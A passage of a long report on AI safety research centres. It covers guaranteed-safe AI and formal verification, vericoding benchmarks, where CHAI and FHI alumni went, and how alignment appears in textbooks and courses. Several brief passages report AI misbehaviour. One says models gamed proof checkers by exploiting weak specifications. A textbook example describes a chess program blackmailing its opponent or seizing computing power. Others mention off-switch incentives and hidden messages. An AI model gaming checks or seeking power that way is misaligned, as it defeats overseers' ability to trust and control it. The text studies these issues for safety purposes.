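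To show that this is the only path, they appeal to a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. That is true in principle of a computer with a finite number of states, because someone could check them all. But when engineers fail to find a proof, one may still exist, because the proof for a safe system might be too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to prefer systems with proofs, but it doesn't show that all the others are unsafe.

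### The three parts of a guarantee

A function that reverses digits needs no description of the outside world, but a self-driving car does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, divide the problem into three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. For a car, it would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own sensors.
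- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

The safety guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Suppose engineers prove that a system is safe according to a model that has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step. The real system then has at least a 90 per cent chance (about 0.999¹⁰⁰) of staying safe for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 37 per cent.

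### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Russell's stated aim for CHAI is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems. Assistance games give the phrase a mathematical meaning, since a designer could try to prove that a machine's behaviour in the game benefits the person it serves. Dalrymple and colleagues include this among their possible specifications. The designer would not have to list every harm in advance, but the proof would need assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Much can depend on those assumptions. In Berkeley's work on the off switch, for example, a machine may have reason to ignore a person who makes too many mistakes.

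CHAI held a workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI in October 2022, almost a year before Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. Russell reports that 51 people attended and that the US National Science Foundation funded it, making it CHAI's first government-funded workshop. Experts in formal methods, control theory and safety engineering met philosophers, lawyers and people from health care and defence to plan research on AI systems that engineers could verify. An online sister workshop discussed ethical principles and governance. The organisers thus separated what AI should do from how to build it, but writing a specification requires answers to both questions.

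### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark's plan requires a way to get readable software out of a trained network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for very small networks. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train networks on a task and look for the smallest one that does it perfectly.
2. Simplify the numbers inside the network without making it less accurate.
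3. Group the network's internal states and work out which whole numbers or binary digits they represent.
4. Find simple formulas that connect the inputs, states and outputs, and write them as a Python program.

Step 3 works because small networks often store information in regular patterns. If the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the states probably represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. A network that had learned to add binary numbers had four groups of states, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry, which people also track when they add on paper.

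MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, did not. The test suited MIPS because the researchers dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described proving that the addition program works for all numbers, not just those in the training data. This applies his whole plan on a small scale, to a network far simpler than a chatbot.

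### Vericoding

A language model can also write verified software directly. Tegmark calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from a description in ordinary English and nobody proves that it works. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications for measuring progress. The team came from MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation and included Tegmark.

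The specifications are for three systems, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for the popular language Rust. Both find much of a proof automatically if the programmer supplies hints. Lean, which mathematicians also use, needs more explicit guidance.

The researchers took problems from existing collections and software manuals, removed any solutions, and had language models translate many of the specifications from one language to another. They asked nine models to write programs with proofs. Their software screened each answer for tricks, such as telling the checker to assume a falsehood, and then ran the checker. A model that failed received the error messages and tried again, usually with a limit of five attempts in total.

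| Language | Tasks that at least one of the nine models solved | Tasks that the best single model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Rust, with Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

The researchers also checked a sample of the successful answers by hand. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but did not prove what the problem's author meant.

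Later tests with harder problems gave lower scores. *AlgoVeri* (2026), published in February, covers classical algorithms and reports 7.8 per cent success in Lean, even with 15 rounds of corrections. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) introduced about a thousand competition problems in Rust. Proof was the main difficulty, and the best model, given both the program and its specification, produced an acceptable proof at the first attempt for only 14 per cent of the problems.

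Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,007 programs correct. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that this took 1,325 theorems and 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The problems include the digit-reversing function, which Opus proved correct in about two minutes.

The researchers had changed the test, translating the problems into Lean and allowing up to 40 official checks per theorem. But 71 per cent of the proofs passed at the first check, and better models clearly account for much of the improvement. With the same tools, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts on a sample of ten theorems, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at most settings. The result isn't directly comparable with the vericoding scores, because Opus received finished programs and only had to prove them correct.

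### Specifying harm

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA-making machines should operate only with a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he points out that biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. To prove a new sequence harmless, someone would have to define harm in terms of molecules and rule out every way the sequence could cause it. Manipulation by a chatbot may be even harder to specify, since people disagree about which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation.

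Omohundro replied in a comment on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He said it would be enough for the machine to make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved. Engineers could specify that now. But the board would then have to determine which sequences were safe, since the proof would not, and useful new ones would have to wait for approval.

Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests specifications that are deliberately too strict. For example, a virus has to enter human cells to infect a person, so a verifier could reject any virus without a proof that none of its proteins would let it enter them. This would be simpler than predicting the course of a disease, though it would block some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that even this is not yet possible.

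She also concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended. For an AI that might manipulate people through its answers, she proposes requiring a proof that any answer it gives is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it has almost no room to hide a message. This protects people without anyone having to define manipulation, but it works only for problems with one right answer, or very few.

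### When the world model is wrong

More broadly, Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model only moves the problem, because engineers who have proved a system safe according to the model still have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes.

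New physics is probably the lesser worry, because existing theories work extremely well for everyday matter. It is much harder to know the state of a particular human body or city in enough detail. Engineers can also overlook weaknesses in the machine itself. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

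Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Engineers could also monitor the system and switch to a simpler backup if events departed from the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but comments that it would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. The objection is a little unfair, since the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring is a way to check that. But it does suggest that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name.

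Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which would mean accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an AI's own model might be as opaque as the rest of it, and finding one harmful plan requires much less knowledge than ruling out every harmful plan. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people examine them.

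### Proofs about large networks

Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds adds that researchers can't simplify the problem by ignoring rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, because their conclusions would then apply to a different system.

Omohundro agrees that direct proofs about such models are impractical and proposes a gatekeeper instead. The network could choose actions by any method, but it would have to provide a proof that each one met the specification, and the gatekeeper would block any action without a proof. This largely answers the objection about size but makes the system depend even more heavily on the specification.

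Tegmark would replace the network altogether. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into verified programs. He and Omohundro had recognised the danger that an AI might need human-level intelligence before it could do this, which some researchers think would be too late. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software will ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, companies will keep using networks for those tasks, and the networks will still need to be made safe.

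### What cheaper proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard parts of their plan were writing programs to meet a specification and proving that the programs met it. They expected AI to take over both tasks, and for short programs it largely has. Verifying a single small operating system once took engineers an enormous effort. At about a dollar a proof, verification could become a routine part of writing software, though large programs with many interacting parts remain much harder to verify.

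Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them. Progress on specifications has been slower. In the original VeriContest tests, the best model wrote correct programs from English descriptions 92 per cent of the time but correct specifications only 48 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but these problems have precise descriptions and known answers, which nobody has for harm.

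Weak specifications also become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce, because a model that searches hard for an answer that passes the checker may find a loophole. *AlgoVeri* reports that models tried to game the verification. When its researchers excluded programs that had valid proofs but didn't follow the instructions, the score of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell by about 15 per cent in Dafny.

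One major funder has already moved towards problems that are easier to specify. David Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In late 2025 ARIA dropped its original plans for the machine-learning part and put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA (2025) explained that protecting critical computer systems would bring results sooner, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first uses. Tegmark's group and the Beneficial AI Foundation are working on a similar problem, verifying the messaging app Signal.

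Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more secure software but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda". Others in the same discussion disagreed, arguing that someone who stole a powerful model could use it for purposes its developer would never allow.

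## Whom the centres trained and where those people went

Some former members of the centres now work for the companies whose AI worried their teachers. Others test those companies' systems for non-profits or have become professors. CHAI's website lists 22 alumni, of whom seven are at AI companies, seven at universities and five at non-profits. FHI's record is less complete, but several of its best-known researchers also went to AI companies.

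### How people joined CHAI

Prospective CHAI doctoral students apply to Berkeley, usually to the computer science department, and try to interest a particular professor. On CHAI's website, for instance, Emma Pierson, who studies inequality and health care, asks applicants to name her in their application. The centre offers money and a research community, but students earn an ordinary Berkeley doctorate.

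Many students have two supervisors, and the second often works in another field. Russell and Sanjit Seshia, a specialist in formal methods, supervise Niklas Lauffer. Vael Gates studied with Tom Griffiths, a psychologist. Students can also change subject partway through a degree. Rohin Shah spent three years on other topics, starting with programs that write programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after deciding that AI safety mattered more.

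CHAI seems to be taking fewer doctoral students than it used to. Of the 20 it lists, five started in 2020, three in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. Some of the earlier students have already finished, which should make the older groups look smaller. The decline is therefore probably real, unless CHAI has been slow to add new names. Funding may be part of the reason, since a professor who accepts a student needs about five years of it and CHAI's main grant ends around 2026.

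Internships are the easier way to join a centre. CHAI (2020) required a background in mathematics and computer science. Research experience in machine learning helped but was not required. Each intern works on a project with a mentor, who is often a doctoral student. According to the advertisement *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author, which helps when applying for a doctorate. At least four interns, including Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, returned to CHAI as doctoral students. Andrew Garber worked during his internship on assistance games in which the AI sees more than the person does, which was also the subject of his later paper on the off switch.

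CHAI lists about 60 former interns, nearly three times its number of alumni. Internships are short, so it would be an overstatement to credit the centre with everything the interns did afterwards.

The third route is for people who already have a doctorate. Despite its title, *CHAI Research Fellow (PhD Students)* advertises postdoctoral posts that combine independent research with work alongside Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. The fellows have included computer scientists and a political scientist, Brian Judge.

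### How people joined FHI

FHI had no computer science department to recruit from, so it brought people in mainly by hiring them, usually on two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg thinks these short contracts favoured people who loved the work over "careerists". They presumably also favoured people who could afford a period of unemployment afterwards.

Many people applied to FHI, but it often found them too narrow and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. So in 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, which paid promising young researchers to spend two years at the institute learning and contributing to its work. Hadshar (2020), in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, announced applications for a third group that August, a few months before Oxford froze recruitment.

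In 2018 FHI also began funding doctoral students in other parts of the university, in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. The scholarships went to people whose interests overlapped with FHI's. FHI encouraged them to join its research, but their host departments examined them. There was also a summer programme for undergraduates.

Berkeley students left with a doctorate that any computer science department or technology company would recognise, while FHI's research scholars had two years of unusual freedom but left without a degree. Their time there counted most with employers who already knew what FHI was.

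### The same people at several centres

Many trainees passed through more than one of these groups. Beth Barnes co-founded a CSER-affiliated student society at Cambridge, then joined CHAI's first group of interns in 2017. Joar Skalse interned at CHAI and received FHI funding for an Oxford doctorate before co-writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Russell and Tegmark. Neel Nanda worked with an FHI researcher and then studied neural networks at CHAI before doing the work on clock arithmetic that the MIT group built on. Eric Michaud also interned at CHAI before he and Tegmark turned small neural networks into Python programs.

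This makes it hard to say which centre trained whom. Adding up the centres' alumni would count some people two or three times, and several had sought out the subject before any centre admitted them. The centres gave these people a valuable place to meet and work, but that does not mean the centres created their interest in the subject.

### Where CHAI's alumni work

The table classifies everyone listed under "Alumni" on CHAI's page by the current job given there. "AI company" means a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

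| Current employer | People | Came to CHAI as doctoral students | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 7 | 3 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| AI company | 7 | 5 | Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI) |
| Non-profit | 5 | 5 | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| Other or not stated | 3 | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise, a self-driving-car company) |
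| Total | 22 | 15 | |

Two of the seven people at universities are still doctoral students. The "other" row includes two people at smaller companies, Cruise and Hortus AI, and counting them as company employees would raise the company total to nine.

Of the seven at AI companies, three are at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one elsewhere in Google and one at Meta. Only Shah, Toyer and Alex Turner are listed on a safety or alignment team. Smitha Milli, at Meta, studies how ranking algorithms affect society. The other three are listed in general research or engineering jobs, which may or may not involve safety.

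The three doctoral alumni listed as professors all started at Berkeley before CHAI opened in 2016. The list shows no university job for anyone who left after 2020. Gates had a postdoctoral post arranged at Stanford but is now at a non-profit, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert had one at Cornell Tech but now runs Hortus AI. The list omits a professor, however, so it doesn't establish that the academic route has closed.

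### What the list leaves out

In CHAI's 2023 progress report, Russell named four new doctoral graduates. Two stayed in academia, Andrea Bajcsy as a professor at Carnegie Mellon and another as a postdoc at Berkeley. The other two went to DeepMind and FAR.AI.

CHAI lists other former members under different headings. Its affiliates include Scott Emmons, who took his doctorate with Russell and went to Google DeepMind, and Rosie Campbell, once the centre's assistant director, who now helps to run Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have welfare. Including Bajcsy, Emmons and Campbell hardly changes the balance, with totals of eight at universities, eight at AI companies, six at non-profits and three others.

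More people are probably missing. Founders Pledge counted 25 to 30 doctoral students at CHAI in 2020–21, but the people on CHAI's page who were students then and those in Russell's report total about 20.

Some entries are also badly out of date. One lists a psychologist's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming, and another does the same for Hadfield-Menell's 2021 start at MIT. Barnes is still listed as a researcher at OpenAI, though she left to found METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do. The totals are good enough to show that no one destination dominates, but not to make a difference of two or three people between categories meaningful.

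### Compared with the rest of the field

Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 provides a rough comparison. Of the people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022, about 71 per cent took jobs in industry and 20 per cent in academia. In 2011 the two shares were almost equal, at a little over 40 per cent each. The share of new AI faculty recruited from industry fell from 13 per cent in 2019 to 7 per cent in 2022.

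Three of CHAI's 15 doctoral alumni (also 20 per cent) are at universities. But only seven (47 per cent) are at companies of any kind, and five (33 per cent) are at non-profits. Nationally, non-profits, government and everything else combined account for only 9 per cent.

On this evidence, CHAI's students were no less likely than other AI graduates to stay in universities, and those who left went to non-profits unusually often. The comparison is loose because it matches the current jobs of 15 CHAI students against other graduates' first jobs, and the national figures date from before ChatGPT had much effect on hiring.

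### Professors and founders

Hadfield-Menell took a master's degree at MIT, wrote the first papers on assistance games with his supervisors at Berkeley, and returned to MIT as an assistant professor. One of his students there, Julian Yocum, then went to CHAI for a doctorate. Erdem Bıyık, whom Sadigh supervised at Stanford, became a postdoctoral researcher with Russell and Dragan and is now a professor at the University of Southern California.

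Some researchers worked at companies without leaving academia for good. Jaime Fernández Fisac worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company, between his Berkeley doctorate and his post at Princeton. Abbeel was already a Berkeley professor when he also worked as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017.

As a student, Dan Hendrycks supervised CHAI interns, including one who studied whether AI agents seek power. He left Berkeley in 2022 to direct the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His research includes testing how models perform in unfamiliar situations and how closely they reflect human values.

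Adam Gleave came to Berkeley from Cambridge, where one of his supervisors was Zoubin Ghahramani, later CFI's first deputy director. At CHAI he helped find the strategy that beat superhuman Go programs. He then founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that Russell calls a research company in his report. Gates also works there.

Two more of the 22 are at non-profits that do work only universities might once have done. Lawrence Chan evaluates large language models at METR. Daniel Filan is a research manager at MATS, which pairs people who want to enter AI safety with experienced mentors for a few months. MATS provides some of the supervision that a five-year doctorate would, but does not award a degree.

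### From CHAI to Google DeepMind

Shah worked on assistance games at Berkeley. He also started the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research that made him one of the better-known people in a small field. He finished his doctorate in 2020 and joined DeepMind's technical safety team.

Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors and a co-author of its central papers, made the most senior move when she became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. She kept her connection with Berkeley. Open Philanthropy made its gift to her laboratory there in February 2025, and she co-wrote the paper on the Minecraft experiment that year.

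CHAI's page lists only her university post. Berkeley has probably gained something from her knowledge of how a large company works. But a professor with a senior job at Google is no longer an outside critic of the company, even if she is frank in private.

### Where FHI's researchers went

Jan Leike was at FHI early in his career. Ough credits him with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind every major chatbot. He later became head of alignment at OpenAI. When he resigned in May 2024, he complained publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He then moved to Anthropic.

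Allan Dafoe, the founder of FHI's governance programme, left Oxford for DeepMind in 2021 and went on to lead safety and governance work for its most advanced models. Oxford made him choose between the university and the company, whereas Abbeel and Dragan could combine a company job with a position at Berkeley, at least for a time.

Owain Evans moved to Oxford in 2015 after a doctorate in philosophy at MIT, according to the MIT Probabilistic Computing Project's *Former Members*. At FHI, he and two research scholars built a test of whether language models answer truthfully, and Ough reports that major developers still use it. Evans now leads an independent group in Berkeley that studies deception in language models and whether they understand their own situation. He also mentors people through MATS.

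Not everyone who left for a company joined a large one. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on off switches at FHI for more than a decade, co-founded a start-up that aims to build safe AI.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the first ten scholars to finish. Three took jobs at the institute, in biotechnology, AI safety and running the scholars programme. Two went on to further degrees, one went to a new Oxford institute for the ethics of AI, and another joined a think tank that studies emerging technology. The eighth, Ozzie Gooen, won a $200,000 grant to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.

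None of the eight joined an AI company, though DeepMind was helping to pay for one of their degrees. FHI hired more of its first graduates than any other employer did, but within months the hiring freeze stopped it from taking on more.

Ough writes that FHI produced a generation of people who now work at leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government. He gives no numbers, and he discloses that his magazine receives money from FHI's former main donor. Sandberg describes an impressive network of alumni and new non-profits, also without numbers. Both are probably right that FHI's influence on careers was large for an institute that never had more than about 40 staff. But people remember the successful alumni, and about 70 per cent of FHI's staff did not have their contracts extended.

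### Tegmark's students and collaborators

Tegmark's MIT group is too small and too recent for a useful count. His master's student Subhash Kantamneni had won a place on Berkeley's doctoral programme in electrical engineering and computer science by April 2025, according to SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025). Two of Tegmark's co-authors, Wes Gurnee and Samuel Marks, have since worked at Anthropic. They had led the studies of how language models represent places and truth, and those research skills are clearly useful to Anthropic for studying its own models.

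Tegmark also belongs to the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), a centre for AI and physics that helps to fund his research. IAIFI's *Alumni* lists eight former postdoctoral fellows. Three are assistant professors, two are postdoctoral researchers, one works at Anthropic and one works at Meta. Tegmark did not necessarily supervise them, but the list suggests that people trained in both physics and AI can find university jobs. Physics departments may be less exposed to the competition for AI researchers, since companies hire few people to do cosmology.

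### Why researchers leave universities

Access to the best models is the reason most specific to alignment. Anyone can send questions to a commercial chatbot or look inside a model whose developer has published it, as the MIT group did with Meta's. But researchers outside a company can't normally look inside its most advanced model or change how it is trained. To test whether a truth probe works on that model, they have to work for the company or get its permission.

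Scale is a related problem. In 2023 Russell cited estimates that GPT-4 had over 600 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Mistral 7B, one of the models in which the MIT group studied the days of the week, has about seven billion, which would make GPT-4 more than 80 times as large. CHAI's own computing cluster is large for a university group but can't train anything like GPT-4. This matters much more to researchers who want to know whether a safety method still works in the largest models than to those who prove theorems about off switches.

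Companies also pay more. FHI had to fit its salaries to Oxford's scale, and Ough says its young administrators could have earned vast sums elsewhere. They came anyway, so pay can't explain everything. It probably matters more to people in their thirties, when a third short contract in an expensive city starts to seem less exciting.

Speed was a particular grievance at FHI. Companies have bureaucracies of their own, but they can usually hire an engineer when they want one.

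Some people did not choose to leave, including many of FHI's junior researchers during the freeze. Oxford had already decided not to keep them, so those who joined AI companies after their contracts ran out should not be counted among the people whom companies drew away from universities.

### The case for working inside companies

Companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, mostly in private. A researcher inside a company may be able to stop it from using a method that outside researchers could show to be unsafe only after the company had published it. Anyone who believes that advanced AI could escape human control within a few years has good reason to want people who take that possibility seriously involved in these decisions.

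Some of the work at CHAI prepared researchers well for jobs at AI companies. Toyer, Emmons and Olivia Watkins helped to build a test of attacks that trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Toyer then joined OpenAI's model safety team, Watkins also joined OpenAI, and Emmons went to Google DeepMind. If the companies had been unable to hire people like these, they would still have released chatbots, but their safety staff might have known less about how chatbots fail.

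The argument is stronger because some alumni became senior. Seven alumni are a tiny part of the workforce of Google, OpenAI and Meta, and most of them cannot set company policy. But Leike, Dragan and Dafoe reached jobs in which they could argue with the people who do.

### The case against it

The contrary view is that universities lost independent critics and the companies gained talented staff who help them work faster. Russell is the best example of why independence matters. In March and April 2023 he attended a meeting on AI in Downing Street, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and met the staff of several US senators. He could call for a pause because no AI company employed him, whereas a senior employee of Google DeepMind probably could not have done the same and kept the job.

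Critics also suspect that safety work inside a company serves other purposes. For example, training with human feedback, Leike's best-known contribution, makes a model more likely to do what people want and less likely to produce something vile, which is progress on alignment. It also turns an erratic text generator into a product that people will pay for. The research probably made AI safer to use and also brought more money into the race to build it.

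A company can also gain respectability from its safety staff, because hiring a well-known alignment researcher reassures customers and regulators whether or not anyone takes the researcher's advice. Leike's complaints when he left OpenAI fit this criticism, although a single resignation can't show what usually happens.

The argument is weaker when it equates leaving a university with losing independence. Gleave, Chan and Evans all left, and none of them works for a company that sells AI. Non-profits are constrained too, since many depend on the same few donors who paid for the centres, and those that test unreleased models need the companies' cooperation. Even so, a researcher at METR is freer to publish an unwelcome result about a model than its developers are. Universities have more clearly lost teaching. When a professor leaves, the university also loses the doctoral students that professor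 would have supervised, and mentoring programmes that last a few months replace only part of that training.

### What would settle the argument

The most direct evidence of whether former members of the centres made a difference would be a record of how often they persuaded companies to delay a release, add a test or abandon a dangerous experiment. If managers usually overruled them, the critics would be right on that point. Most of this evidence is confidential, and what becomes public is skewed towards the arguments they lost, because people who lose may resign and say why, while those who win usually stay and say nothing.

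It also matters who would have taken the job instead. If OpenAI would otherwise have hired an equally capable engineer who cared less about safety, Toyer made the company a little more careful and no faster. If nobody else could have done the work, he may have made the company both safer and faster, and it matters which effect was larger. The critics' claim about the race is strongest for people with rare skills, who are also best placed to make a difference from inside.

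The effect on universities would be the easiest to measure. Someone could follow every student who began an AI doctorate at Berkeley between 2016 and 2021, whether or not they were in CHAI, and record each job they held over the next ten years. If CHAI's students joined companies as often as their classmates did, the centre can't have caused the drain. If they joined more often, perhaps because its reputation helped them get jobs on safety teams, the critics would have a point. The study could also check whether departments replaced the people who left with others who worked on alignment.

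CHAI and the computer science department already hold most of the names and dates that such a study would need. The study would be harder to do for FHI, because the institute no longer exists and its staff came from many fields, with no obvious group of classmates for comparison.

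## AI alignment in textbooks and university courses

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, has probably introduced more students to alignment than any of the centres' courses. CHAI reports that over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it. Since 2020 Russell and Norvig have warned in the first chapter that building machines with fixed objectives is probably a mistake, but most of the other thousand pages still explain how to build such machines. Courses devoted to AI safety are newer and rely much more on recent research papers than on the popular books.

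### From the third edition to the fourth

The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Stuart Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions.

Fourteen years later, the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* still left the subject to the back of the book. It gave the ethics and risks of AI about six pages in chapter 26 and returned at the very end to the question of what happens if AI succeeds. The preface does not list safety among the major changes since the previous edition. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* points out that the first five risks, which include unemployment and too much leisure, get only a paragraph or two each.

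In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig (2020) moved the problem to chapter 1 and argued the case themselves, whereas they had previously reported other people's views. They call giving a machine a fully specified objective the "standard model", and consider it "probably not the right model in the long run". It works for chess, which comes with an objective, but is harder to apply to a self-driving car. Every journey carries some risk, so a car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, and somebody has to decide how much risk a journey is worth.

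In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig describe a chess program that can act beyond the board and whose only goal is to win. It might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power, which they see as the logical result of that goal. They want machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, as in Russell's research at Berkeley. *Human Compatible* had made the same argument to general readers six months earlier. Chapter 1 of *Artificial Intelligence* also lists *Superintelligence* among the reasons concern about AI had spread.

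The technical results are scattered through the book. Russell and Norvig number some chapters differently in the international edition, which is the source of the page counts here:

| Subject | Chapter in the US edition | Space in the international edition |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown preferences, including the off switch | 16 | About 4 pages |
| Assistance games | 18 | Part of a chapter on decisions involving several agents |
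| Learning goals from behaviour | 22 | About 3 pages |
| Ethics and safety | 27 | About 19 pages |

Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in their textbook still assumes a known objective, because almost all AI research had done so. In 2020, there was very little research on uncertain objectives with which to rewrite the whole book.

The introduction also overstates one result. Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. This is true in their model, in which a robot decides whether to book a hotel room for somebody or ask first, but not of machines in general. A designer could instead reward a machine for shutting down, although that causes other problems. A student who stopped after chapter 1 might think the shutdown problem was closer to being solved than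 it is.

### Whether students reach those pages

Nobody seems to have measured how many courses that assign Russell and Norvig's textbook also teach its pages on alignment. Courses have little time to cover the whole book. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig estimated that each of the 27 chapters needed about a week of lectures, or two semesters in all, and the fourth edition is no shorter.

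A lecturer with one semester will probably teach some of chapter 1 and can easily drop chapter 27. The sections on unknown preferences and on learning goals from behaviour come near the ends of their chapters, so a lecturer who has fallen behind is likely to skip them. Many students therefore probably read the warning without working through the mathematics.

National guidelines also leave little time for alignment. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), by Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, describes the computer science curriculum recommended by a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The curriculum gives AI 12 of its 270 core hours, and those 12 hours have to cover search, knowledge representation and machine learning as well as AI's applications and effects on society.

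Some lecturers teach Russell's ideas. Slides from a UC Davis course set out his three principles for beneficial machines and explain the off-switch problem. An Oxford course on machine learning and economics includes the opening of *Human Compatible* in its materials, one of the few clear cases of a popular book appearing in a technical course.

### Other textbooks

Most other standard textbooks give alignment less attention. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, has no chapter on it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto discuss it in the last chapter of *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where they warn that a program may find unwanted ways to earn its reward, and refer readers to Bostrom. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) ends with a chapter on ethics that includes a section on value alignment.

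Dan Hendrycks, the former Berkeley student who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). He begins with four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and AI that escapes human control. Only one main chapter is about making a single AI system safe. Others cover safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics, collective action and governance.

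Russell approaches alignment mathematically. Hendrycks gives more weight to the people building AI, since a company racing its competitors might not use a safe design even if one existed. Hendrycks's book is a better introduction to why AI might go wrong in practice, but a student who wanted to prove something about an AI's off switch, or program an assistant that learns what people want, would need Russell and Norvig's textbook.

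### Teaching at Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT

CHAI had an annotated reading list by about December 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In 2018, Russell and Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the centre, taught a Berkeley seminar called "Safety and control for artificial general intelligence", which appears in *EA syllabi and teaching materials*, a list of courses related to effective altruism. The seminar covered cognitive science, utility theory, cybersecurity, human-machine interaction and political science, according to AISafety.info's *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* Few textbooks at the time covered all these subjects together.

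Berkeley also lets students teach one another for credit. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), which compares safety courses in several countries, describes a student-led introduction to AI safety there, with readings, written reflections and two or three small projects.

Cambridge's two centres teach through master's degrees. CFI has a part-time degree in AI ethics and society, for people with jobs, and a full-time one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. CSER's newer degree is in global risk and resilience. All three draw mainly on the humanities and social sciences, as the centres' research does, so graduates would need further training to do technical alignment research. The degrees also give the centres a regular place in the university's teaching, which their research grants don't.

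Tan and colleagues include one MIT course, Ethics for Engineers, which uses case discussions and essays and has little technical practice. MIT students have had to look elsewhere for some of what it doesn't cover, including to a student-run reading group and a course at Harvard.

### Stanford and Toronto

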